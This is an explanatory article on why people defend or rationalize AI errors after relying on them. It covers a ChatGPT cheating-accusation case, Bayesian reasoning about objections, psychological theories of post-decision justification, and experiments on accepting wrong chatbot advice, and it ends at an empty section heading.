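# How people rationalize AI errors once they have relied on them

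## What counts as rationalizing an AI error

People who rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) system sometimes defend its answer after it has proved wrong. They explain the mistake away, blame the person who found it, or build more work on it. Psychologists described this kind of behaviour decades before chatbots existed. Research on people who use AI, and especially large language models (programs such as ChatGPT that learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text), is much more recent. People discussing this subject often conflate accepting a wrong answer, inventing reasons for having accepted it, and sticking with it after the error is revealed. A person can do any one of these without the others. The difference matters to hospitals, courts and AI developers because many of their plans depend on a human reviewer to catch the system's errors.

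### One case in five steps

Usually, someone asks an AI a question, accepts a wrong answer, grows confident in it, and then, when challenged, either corrects the answer or defends it.

In May 2023 an agriculture instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce used ChatGPT to check whether his students had written their own final assignments. According to NBC News' *College instructor put on blast for accusing students of using ChatGPT* (2023), he told the class by email that he pasted their work into the chatbot and that it would tell him "if the program generated the content".

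The instructor treated ChatGPT's yes, when asked whether it had written their work, as a finding and told students they would receive an X, the mark for incomplete work. ChatGPT could not recognise its own prose or look up what it had written for other people, so its answer was almost no evidence. Inside Higher Ed called the method "misguided".

As a reason for confidence, he also told the class that he had tested each paper twice, and that both times the chatbot replied that it had written every one. Asking the same program the same question again only repeats the first test, and a tool that answers yes to every paper can't distinguish honest students from the others. Only he knows how sure he felt, but a rise in confidence at this stage would be ordinary. Across the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), merely having access to AI advice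 that was usually wrong nearly stopped participants from answering "I don't know" and also made them more confident.

Students protested within days, and some sent in Google Docs timestamps to show that they had written the essays themselves, according to The Hill's *Professor attempts to fail students after falsely accusing them of using ChatGPT*.

At the last step, a person can stand by the judgment or reverse it, and the instructor did both. He wrote to one student, with an obscenity, that he would not grade ChatGPT's work. By the end of the week he had reversed his position, according to KETR's *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023). Texas A&M University-Commerce announced that nobody had failed the class, that it had cleared several students, and that several others had chosen to write a new assignment. It added that one student had admitted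 using ChatGPT in the course. That admission complicates the case but also makes it more typical, because AI errors are often partial, and people who relied on the output can point to the part that was right.

### The terms

Reliance means using an AI's output, in whole or in part, as one's own answer, decision or work. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice. People can rely on output they don't fully trust. For example, an analyst on a tight deadline may paste in a paragraph she half distrusts. If it turns out to be false, she has no belief in it to defend, but she may well want to protect her reputation.

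Overreliance is relying on an AI's output when it is wrong, or more than its accuracy warrants. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that overreliance is a behaviour, not a feeling. Their example is a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole despite having the expertise to do otherwise. They add that overreliance is hard to detect when there is no clear benchmark for a correct answer, as with advice about a relationship or a career. Rationalizing an error has the same limit, because nobody can show that it happened without first showing that there was an error.

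Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. It produces two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when a radiologist orders a biopsy because software has marked a harmless shadow as a tumour. If the software marks nothing and she therefore misses a real tumour, she makes an error of omission.

Some definitions of commission error are stricter than others. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) counts any case of following incorrect advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) counts only cases in which someone abandons a correct judgement for an incorrect automated cue. To apply the stricter definition, a researcher has to know what the person thought before seeing the machine's answer. Many experiments don't record that initial judgement, and it is almost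 never recorded in real workplaces.

Researchers first studied automation bias in aircraft cockpits, where the warning systems and flight computers were far simpler than today's AI. The evidence on AI comes from other settings, such as clinics, classrooms, courts and online experiments. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

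Unlike these terms, rationalization covers what happens after someone has submitted an answer. It means explaining a choice with reasons that did not produce it, as if they had. Suppose a student copies a date from a chatbot without thinking and, when a friend questions it, says he went with it because it fitted the rest of the chapter. If he never looked at the rest of the chapter, he has rationalized. The clearest examples are those in which the reason could not have produced the choice, as with pilots who remembered confirmatory signals that had never appeared. People can also rationalize a correct answer, and usually nobody finds out.

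Escalation of commitment is putting more into a failing course of action because one has already chosen it or invested in it. A programmer might accept a faulty AI-written function, watch the tests fail, and spend the afternoon rewriting everything else to suit it. She has escalated if she kept going because of the work she had already put into the function, whether or not she gave anyone a reason. Sometimes continuing is the easiest way to finish, and continuing for that reason is sensible and doesn't count as escalation.

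### When defending the AI is reasonable

Standing by an AI's answer when someone objects is not a fault in itself, because the objector may be wrong. In the experiment reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and could then switch. When their own choice was wrong and the AI's was right, participants with experience of AI switched only 47.1% of the time, and those without it 51.0%. Defining rationalizing to include everyone who sides with an AI would mean treating the failure to switch in these cases as good judgement.

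Arithmetic gives a better test. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on a certain kind of question. An independent checker, such as a colleague who knows the field, judges correctly 80% of the time, whether the AI's answer is right or wrong. She says that one of its answers is wrong. How much should our confidence in that answer fall?

Out of 1,000 such answers, 900 would be right and 100 wrong. The checker would mistakenly object to a fifth of the right ones (180) and correctly object to four fifths of the wrong ones (80). The AI would be right in 180 of these 260 cases, so an objection should lower belief in its answer from 90% to 180/260, or about 69%. A second, equally accurate checker working separately would object to 36 of those 180 right answers and 64 of the 80 wrong ones. Of the 100 answers both checkers reject, 36 are right, so belief should then fall to 36%.

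The general rule is Bayes' theorem in its odds form. Each objection multiplies the odds that the answer is right by the checker's error rate over her success rate, here 0.2/0.8, or one quarter. Odds of 9 to 1 become 9 to 4 and then 9 to 16. The starting point makes a large difference:

| AI's accuracy on this kind of question | After one objection | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 37% | 13% | 4% |
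| 90% | 69% | 36% | 12% |
| 99% | 96% | 86% | 61% |

So a person who says "I still think the AI is probably right" after one objection may be reasoning well, and if the AI is very accurate, the same may be true after three. But 69% confidence is too low to justify failing a student. Rationalizing means keeping one's confidence near 90% and finding reasons to justify it, or deciding that the checkers must be unreliable because they disagreed.

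That second move is partly justified. If the AI is usually right, a checker who contradicts it has probably made a mistake, so her disagreement is mild evidence that she is a poor checker. Suppose there is a 75% chance that she is a good checker, who is right nine times in ten, and a 25% chance that she is merely guessing. Her average accuracy is then still 80%. After she disagrees, the chance that she is a good checker falls from 75% to about 52%. Confidence in the AI's answer should still fall to 69%, as before, because that figure already allows for the possibility that she is guessing. Anyone who lowers their opinion of her and uses that to return to 90% confidence has counted the AI's good record twice. One check is to ask whether the same person would have trusted her if she had agreed. If so, they are not dismissing her because of her competence.

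Librarians see something close to this. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* reports the Library of Virginia's estimate that ChatGPT now generates 15% of the reference questions the library receives by email, some of them with invented citations. Sarah Falls, who runs researcher engagement there, suggests that people do not seem to believe librarians who tell them a record does not exist, according to Gizmodo's *Librarians Aren't Hiding Secret Books From You That Only AI Knows About*. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose archives attract similar requests, states in its *Important notice* that a missing reference does not mean it "is withholding information". A user who suspects the archive of hiding the document is treating its denial as a reason to distrust the archive.

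Patrons do have some reason to doubt the librarian, though, because a librarian cannot prove that an article does not exist. Emilia Marcyk of Michigan State University told WCMU (2026) that she can only show that the article is missing from where it ought to be. She also said that before ChatGPT she could be fairly certain that any citation a patron sent her existed somewhere. Readers who formed their habits in those years start from an assumption that used to be about right. The reports of disbelief also come from librarians, who see the patron for a few minutes and have their own reasons to be exasperated.

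The arithmetic holds only if the checkers make their mistakes independently. Two colleagues who looked the answer up on the same website count as one checker, so belief should stay at 69%. The starting figure must also fit the question. A chatbot's 90% accuracy on history questions does not justify starting at 90% when the question is whether it wrote a particular essay. The Texas instructor made this mistake before any student had complained.

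### Sincere reasons and knowing excuses

A person who rationalizes believes the reasons they give. Someone who fears a fine, a bad grade or dismissal may give the same reasons knowing they are false, which makes them an excuse. The two call for different remedies, because a threat of punishment may deter someone from making excuses, but someone who is rationalizing doesn't think they have anything to own up to.

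An explanation that someone believes and one they give to save face look alike from the outside. In *Would I regret being different?* (2025), one respondent blamed a failed piece of AI-assisted work on "incorrect or insufficient prompting rather than anything wrong with AI in itself". The respondent may have believed this or may have been trying to save face, and the explanation may also have been true.

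An official record may not show whether a person who gave a false account of an AI error was rationalizing, making excuses or honestly mistaken. In Britain, West Midlands Police helped to justify a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters at a football match in November 2025 with intelligence that included a fixture that had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from "one individual doing one Google search". Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that he later apologised and acknowledged that the fixture came from Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant. In his letter of apology, which the Spectator's diarist Steerpike quoted, he wrote that colleagues had advised him it was a Google search and that his belief was "honestly held". That may be true, in which case he passed on a false account in good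 faith and neither rationalized nor made excuses. The letter is not enough to establish this, because he would have written the same thing if he had been dishonest.

More evidence does not necessarily show what people sincerely believed. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, gathered about 200 documents and carried out 20 interviews, including one with Guildford. *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* (Jacques, 2026) reports that its chief inspector concluded that "confirmation bias", the habit of reading new information as support for what one already believes, had influenced the force's recommendation. That conclusion is about how the force came to recommend the ban, not what anyone sincerely believed once the questions started. The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (2026), was still corresponding with MPs about its own investigation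 in August.

Two kinds of evidence would help to tell a sincere reason from an excuse. The first is a record, made before any challenge, of what the person saw and thought when accepting the answer, since a reason that appears only after a complaint is suspect. The second is whether people still give the reason when the stakes change. If they stop giving it once nobody can be punished, it was probably an excuse. If an anonymous volunteer who faces no punishment still gives it, it is more likely sincere than not, although no experimenter can entirely remove the penalty of embarrassment. Lawyers explaining invented citations to a judge who can fine them have much more to lose than that volunteer, so their explanations are weaker evidence of what they believed.

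## Theories of why people justify decisions after making them

Psychologists have four main explanations of why people give sincere but false reasons for their decisions. People may be relieving discomfort about a decision, guessing at causes they cannot observe, preparing to persuade others, or trying to learn something from their own behaviour. Psychologists tested these explanations in experiments using toasters, stockings and photographs of faces, and only some of the results have held up. The explanations lead to different predictions about who will defend an AI's mistake, and when.

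### Discomfort after a choice

Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance starts from conflicting beliefs, such as "I am a careful accountant" and "I filed a figure that a chatbot made up". Festinger (1962), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared the resulting discomfort to hunger because it drives people to relieve it. They can change their behavior or their beliefs, or even distort what they perceive. Once someone can't take an action back, the main option left is to change their opinion of it.

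His student Brehm ran the founding experiment on choices in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956). He asked 225 women at the University of Minnesota to rate eight products, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on an eight-point scale. Most then chose one of two products to keep, and the experimenter boxed it and put it with their belongings. The women then rated all eight products again.

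After students chose between two products, their ratings shifted in favor of the one they had chosen. The gap between the two ratings widened by 0.92 points when the products had started out close together and by 0.62 points when they had started further apart, after a correction for the ordinary drift of repeated ratings. The difference between those two figures could easily be due to chance. Among students who had also read a short report on the products' strengths and weaknesses, the figures were 0.79 and 0.11, and that difference was statistically reliable. Students who received a product as a gift, without choosing it, did not come to like it more.

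Festinger also described an experiment by Jon Jecker in which high school girls chose between two records. Girls who knew they would get only the record they chose re-rated the records in favour of their choice. Those still waiting to hear whether they would get both did not change their ratings this way. If the same holds for AI, a student who is still drafting an essay has little reason to defend a chatbot's false claim, because she can delete it, but she will probably start to see the claim more favourably after she hands the essay in.

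The theory also predicts that people with a good excuse will defend themselves less. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) persuaded students to tell the next participant that a tedious hour of tasks had been fun. Students paid $1 to lie later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid $20, who had an obvious reason to lie. By the same logic, an employee whose manager orders her to use an AI should feel less need to defend its errors than one who chose it herself. Barry Staw applied this idea to business in a 1976 experiment on people who kept investing in a failing division they had chosen.

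### Problems with the dissonance experiments

Later researchers mostly replaced the money with a reminder about free choice. They ask students to write in favour of a policy they dislike, and either remind them that they may refuse or tell them to begin. According to the theory, students who know they could have refused should shift their opinions further towards what they wrote.

In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues tested this on 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. In most of the laboratories, the unpopular policy was a rise in the students' own tuition fees. Students who were reminded that they could refuse rated their freedom to do so at 6.50 on a nine-point scale, against 4.44 for those who were not. But the reminder had no detectable effect on their opinions. Support for the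 policy averaged 2.60 with the reminder and 2.66 without it, both higher than the 2.14 in a third group, who wrote about unrelated policies. The 1983 experiment on which the team modelled its own had reported a very large effect of choice, with ten students in each group.

Arguing for the policy moved students' opinions by about half a point, and being free to refuse did not move them further. Students who argued against their own views reported feeling more uncomfortable and conflicted, but among those who had freely agreed to write, the more uncomfortable ones ended up less favourable to the policy. If discomfort had driven the change, they should have ended up more favourable. A simpler explanation, which Vaidis and colleagues could not rule out, is that people who spend five minutes listing arguments for something partly persuade themselves.

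Defenders of the theory replied that the students who heard no reminder still felt fairly free, since 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that in nine earlier studies the supposedly unfree group had felt even freer, and the researchers had still reported the effect. Another team reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued for the policy, those who felt freer changed their minds more. Sleegers and colleagues point out that strong opinions could produce this pattern without dissonance, because people with strong views may feel less free when writing against them and may also be less likely to change their minds. They also agree that the failure of one method does not refute the whole theory.

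It weakens the prediction about the employee and her manager. If writing the arguments is what changes minds, someone who had no say in using an AI could still become attached to its answer by writing the memo that supports it.

*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) identifies a different problem with Brehm's method, which can show a widening gap even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 people rank fifteen posters, and all of them put poster A 7th and poster B 9th. A single ranking is only a rough measure of taste, so suppose also that 75 of them really prefer A by four places and 25 really prefer B by four places. The average preference is then two places in A's favour, which matches the first ranking.

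Now each person chooses the poster they really prefer and ranks all fifteen again, this time accurately. For the 75 who chose A, its lead grows from two places to four, a gain of two. For the 25 who chose B, it goes from two places behind to four places ahead, a gain of six. On average, the chosen poster gains (75 × 2 + 25 × 6) / 100 = 3 places on the rejected one, although nobody's taste has changed. The gain appears because the calculation groups people by their choices, which reflect their real preferences more accurately than the first ranking did.

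Brehm left out 48 students who chose the product they had rated lower. In the poster example, if the 25 people who chose B were left out, the rest would still show an average gain of two places, while an unsorted comparison group would show none. Brehm noted that the omitted students' ratings had, if anything, also shifted in favour of what they chose. He took this as reassurance, but the artefact would produce the same shift.

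To measure the artefact, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank fifteen art prints twice. Half chose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th before ranking them all again, and the chosen print gained 2.20 places on the rejected one. The other half chose after the second ranking. In that ranking, the print they later chose had already gained 1.75 places on the other, which the choice could not have caused.

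The remaining difference of 0.45 places was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But with 40 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from about −0.9 to 1.8 places, so the experiment could not exclude a moderate effect of choosing. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), showed that the theorem behind the criticism is incorrect as Chen and Risen stated it. Even so, Alós-Ferrer and Granic, in *Does choice change preferences?* (2021), call the original method "regrettably flawed".

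The best reply came from 43 studies that corrected for the problem. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined them, with 2,191 participants in all, and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations and no evidence that publication bias explained it. Choosing something probably makes people like it somewhat more. But these studies averaged only about 50 participants each, and small studies had also supported the effect of reminding people about free choice for decades before the large test failed to find it. A preference for a toaster is also easier to change than a belief about a fact, because nobody can show that the preference is false.

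### Guessing at one's own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) explained such justifications without assuming, as dissonance theory does, that people have a motive to fool themselves. They argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked why they did something, people infer a plausible reason, much as an onlooker would, and sincerely report it as their own.

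Their best-known evidence came from shoppers who compared four pairs of nylon stockings without knowing that the pairs were identical. Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* that the shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. They talked about differences between the stockings, and none mentioned position. When the interviewers suggested that position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

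Critics doubted that the shoppers' explanations were wrong. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had asked people about effects they could not observe. Discovering that position matters requires comparing many shoppers, and each shopper saw the stockings only once. Position may also have affected their choices by changing how the stockings seemed. Someone who handles four identical pairs from left to right may find the last one softest. "It felt softer" would then be a true report of why she chose it, even though she doesn't know why it felt softer.

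In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked participants why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, many explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the face they had rejected had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked was not wearing any.

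This effect is called choice blindness, and it avoids the problem with the stocking study because the experimenter knows what the participant chose. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented it in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* as a way to revive Nisbett and Wilson's research programme, which they thought researchers had constantly cited but never continued. People's reasons for choosing swapped faces were as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for real choices. This suggests that people may produce both kinds of reason in the same way, although different processes can produce similar reasons.

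Some participants may have noticed the swap and been too polite to object. According to The Psychologist, Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards had confirmed that the blindness was real. But Wu cites later pupil measurements suggesting that some people register a swap without reporting it. People also notice more swaps when they care about the subject. In studies of moral and political attitudes, they caught between a third and a half of the swaps as they happened. And a participant who lists what is attractive about the wrong photograph may be describing it accurately and be mistaken only about when she had those thoughts.

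That mistake would be easy to make with AI. Suppose someone accepts a chatbot's answer without much thought, and a colleague later asks why. She rereads the answer, finds something plausible in it and reports that as her reason. On this theory, she would do the same if the answer were correct, so a false reason isn't evidence that she is protecting herself. Wu's participants overlooked most swaps when they compared pieces of AI-written text. But AI users may understand their choices better than the shoppers did, because Nisbett and Wilson expected people to name the true cause when it is obvious, and an AI's advice is a very obvious cause.

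Jonathan Haidt applied a similar idea to morality in 2001. He and his colleagues told students about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using two kinds of contraception, with no harm to either. Most students said this was wrong. Many gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as the risk of birth defects, and kept their verdict after the interviewer refuted those reasons. Haidt concluded that quick emotional reactions usually produce moral verdicts, and that people then reason to defend the verdict they have already reached.

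In 2015 Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman reported that many readers did not believe that the siblings in Haidt's story would come to no harm. Harm was a real reason for those readers' judgment, so they had nothing to rationalize. Someone who keeps defending an AI's answer after a correction may likewise not be rationalizing, because she may not believe the correction. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) report that people followed a chatbot's moral advice just as readily when it came without an argument, and suggest that Haidt's account fits this behavior.

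### Arguing for an audience

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge other people's arguments, and that reasoning works less well when someone uses it alone to find the truth. If they are right, people should be lazy and one-sided when they argue for their own conclusions and much stricter when they judge other people's.

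In 2016, Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two of the choice blindness researchers tested whether people judge their own arguments less critically than other people's. Participants solved logic problems and wrote down their reasons. Later they judged arguments that supposedly came from other people, one of which was really their own. More than half of those who did not recognize their own argument rejected it, and they were more likely to reject it if their answer had been wrong. A person might therefore scrutinize an answer properly while she thinks of it as the chatbot's, but stop once she has put it in her own report.

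The experiment does not establish why people reason, because it would have had the same result if people were simply careless about anything they already believed, with or without an audience. People also often reject good arguments from opponents, which fits poorly with the theory's claim that people reason well when they judge other people's arguments. Mercier and Sperber can answer that listeners have good reason to be wary of anyone trying to persuade them, but that answer makes the theory harder to test.

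Research on accountability gives more direct evidence that an audience matters. In a 1983 experiment by Philip Tetlock, people read evidence about a criminal case, some with the prosecution's points first and others with the defence's. They gave too much weight to whatever came first unless they were told before reading that they would have to justify their verdict. Telling them only after reading did not reduce this bias, because the warning helped by making people take in the evidence more fairly.

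Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger found in 1989 that accountability, the prospect of having to justify a view, can also lead people to think up more defences of that view if they have already committed themselves to it. In their 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people learn of it before they form an opinion, do not know what their audience thinks, and expect the audience to care about accuracy and about how they reached their decision. People tend to say what the audience wants to hear when they know what that is.

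Few workplaces meet all of these conditions. A team whose manager is proud of the new AI tool, for example, knows which explanation will please him. The Texas instructor's case met almost none of them, because he had announced his accusation to the whole class before anyone asked him to justify it. Researchers have since tested how accountability affects people who supervise automated systems. There too, asking people to explain their reasoning is most likely to help if it happens before they have accepted the machine's answer.

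### Learning from one's own choices

Fiery Cushman argued in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) that people can benefit from inventing reasons for their actions afterward. Habits, instincts and social customs guide much of what people do and often contain useful information that nobody has put into words. Suppose a cook throws out a piece of fish on impulse and then decides that it must have smelled wrong. He may be wrong about why he threw it out, since he may not have noticed any smell. But if his habit developed over years of handling fish, the invented reason may still lead him to a true belief about that piece and a sensible rule for the next one.

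Cushman's paper proposes a theory but reports no experiment of its own. The closest tests of the theory are studies of whether people learn about their tastes from choices that reveal nothing about those tastes. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), people rated holiday destinations before and after making a blind choice, which their existing preferences could not have guided. Their ratings shifted towards what they had chosen, but did not shift when a computer chose for them.

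In an experiment with real money and no deception, Alós-Ferrer and Granic offered people in Britain a choice between a lottery and an alternative. The alternative was plainly better or plainly worse, so almost anyone would reject or accept the lottery as the researchers intended. People then chose between the same lottery and a new one that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. They picked the original lottery about as often when they had accepted it earlier as when they had rejected it.

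Cushman's theory can accommodate both results, even though they seem to conflict. The holiday experiment used a cover story about subliminal choice, so participants had some reason to think that their picks reflected a hidden preference. Participants in the lottery experiment could see that they had taken the better offer because it paid more, so they learned nothing new about their tastes. This interpretation was made after the fact, and other differences between the experiments might explain the results just as well. For example, a sum of money is harder to reinterpret than a holiday.

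When the theory is applied to AI, it matters how much a user can learn from the fact that she accepted an answer. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on a certain kind of question, and a user who looks its answers over accepts 95% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, she would accept 760 of the 800 right ones and 120 of the 200 wrong ones, so 760 of the 880 answers she accepted, or 86%, would be right. Thinking "I must have had some reason to go with it" should therefore raise her confidence in an answer by only six percentage points. A user who accepts everything learns nothing from having accepted an answer, so her confidence should stay at 80%, but she may misremember herself as someone who checks and become more confident than she should be.

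Cushman's theory is weakest at explaining what people do after they discover the error. Someone who is sensibly learning from her own behaviour should drop the reason she invented once a reliable source shows her that the answer was wrong. If people keep defending the answer, the theory can't explain why unless it also assumes that they want to reduce their discomfort or justify themselves to others.

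### Where the theories disagree about AI

Nobody designed these theories to explain AI use, so their predictions about it are inferences. The clearest test would compare people who chose to use an AI with people who had to, with some in each group explaining themselves in private and others in front of someone. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, neither difference should have much effect on the explanations people give.

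The effect of having an AI to blame is harder to predict. Vaidis and colleagues list denial of responsibility among the ways people relieve dissonance, and "the AI got it wrong" is an easy denial. A person who can say that has less need to insist that the answer was right. But the excuse only works if the audience accepts it. A lawyer whose judge forbids using AI may do better to defend the work as her own.

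| Theory | Does it matter whether the person chose to use the AI? | Does an audience matter? | Does having an AI to blame weaken or strengthen the defence of its answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | Yes, though the largest test found no effect of choice | Somewhat, because public statements are harder to take back | Weakens it |
| Poor access to one's own reasons | No | No | Weakens it slightly, because the true cause is easy to name |
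| Arguing for an audience | Only if the audience holds the person responsible for the choice | Yes, especially if the demand to explain comes after the decision | Weakens it if the audience accepts the excuse, strengthens it if using AI is the offence |
| Learning from one's own choices | Yes, because a forced choice reveals little about one's own judgement | No | Weakens it |

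## Experiments on accepting wrong AI answers

People can only defend an AI's wrong answer if they have first accepted it. Researchers usually measure how often people accept wrong answers by giving them a task and an AI adviser, planting errors in the advice, and leaving them free to ignore it. The share who accept wrong advice has ranged from about one in ten to more than nine in ten. It depends largely on how sure people were beforehand and whether anyone told them when the AI was wrong.

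### Puzzles with a rigged chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people, using seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

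In the first study, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 had an optional chat window next to each puzzle, connected to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time. Those with the chat opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time.

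People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answer was the tempting one, and people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many who followed it would have made the same mistake without it. The 31.5% figure understates the influence because it includes all the times people never opened the chat. Dividing the overall fall in accuracy (14.3 points) by the share of faulty trials on which people opened the chat (52.8%) gives a better estimate. By that estimate, asking the faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by about 27 points. Even if everyone who overrode it then solved the puzzle, accuracy fell from roughly 47% to 20%, so more than half of those who would have found the answer themselves got it wrong after asking. The calculation assumes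 that having the chat available did not affect accuracy when people left it unopened.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. Their accuracy, averaged over cases where the chatbot was right and cases where it was wrong, rose only from about 46% to 51%. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not detectably less confident than the others.

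Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. But they counted answers and did not measure scrutiny directly, so someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing counts the same as someone who copied the answer. If a colleague later asked why they chose it, the first person could report a real reason, while the second would have to admit to copying or make up a reason.

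A second study gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles but followed wrong advice about as often as participants with unlimited time (72.3% versus 74.6%).

The third study, with 450 people recruited online, tested whether money and feedback would help people reject wrong AI answers. One group earned 20 cents and entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They still accepted most of the wrong AI answers they saw, but they rejected 42.3% of them, compared with 20.0% in the group with neither money nor feedback. They also followed the AI's right answers slightly more often, so they had not simply become suspicious of all its answers.

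Some of that improvement came from trying harder in general. Everyone also solved one puzzle without the chatbot, and the group with money and feedback got it right 64.2% of the time, against 42.4% for the others. When the chatbot was available but wrong, those rates were 45.5% and 30.7%. The wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points in the group with incentives and 12 in the other. The difference between those drops could be chance, but there is no sign that the incentives reduced the harm from wrong answers. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, this study can't be used to tell which of them helped.

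### Learning from a bad record

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback without payment. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI model that the researchers had instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, whether right or wrong.

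The first four conversations gave the model a track record of being right every time for some participants and wrong every time for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded who switched to its answer.

| Experiment | How sure participants were on the last question | Did they learn the right answers along the way? | Switched to a model that had been right | Switched to a model that had been wrong |
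|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students, half of whom saw only a one-line hint) | Very sure, and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | Very sure, and right | No | 38% | 48% |

In the first two experiments, the model's last answer was right for about half of the participants. In the third, it was always wrong. The researchers used the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so anyone who switched gave up a correct answer. The percentages for the third experiment come from the students who held conversations, about 50 in each group.

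Without feedback, being wrong four times in a row did not make the model less persuasive, as the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. Participants in the second experiment still rated the model with the bad record as wrong more often than the one with the good record (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). In their first conversation, before the model had any record, they were also less likely to give in to a false claim than to a true one. But they didn't act on these doubts when they reached a question they knew little about.

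Feedback only partly corrected participants' tendency to accept wrong answers. In the first experiment, 61% of participants went with the model's answer on a question they were unsure about, even though they had just watched it fail four times. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, because people change their answers when they are guessing. On a two-choice question, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because people can pick the other option.

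Feedback also made people more likely to give up a correct answer, because it led them to rely on the model that had been right. Of those who received feedback, 67% gave up a correct answer after seeing the model's argument against it, compared with 38% of those who had the same model but no feedback. Regular checking can build trust in a good AI and so make its next mistake harder to catch.

A fourth experiment, with 386 adults recruited online, compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with human advisers. In the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, 83% of people who disagreed with GPT-5 switched to its answer, versus 50% of those who disagreed with a human. The human advisers were other participants rather than experts. They often didn't know the answer, and their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Participants' trust in the AI started high, which left little room for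 it to grow, and it fell only when feedback exposed mistakes.

Across the experiments, people who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at first, but they were not detectably harder to talk out of their answers. Those who said they enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

These models were trying to win an argument, whereas an ordinary chatbot that gets a date wrong isn't arguing for that date and might drop it at the first objection. The third experiment gives a rough idea of how much the arguing mattered. Among participants who saw only a one-line hint, supposedly from an AI, stating which answer was correct, 17% switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

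### Checking an AI's work and judging one's own

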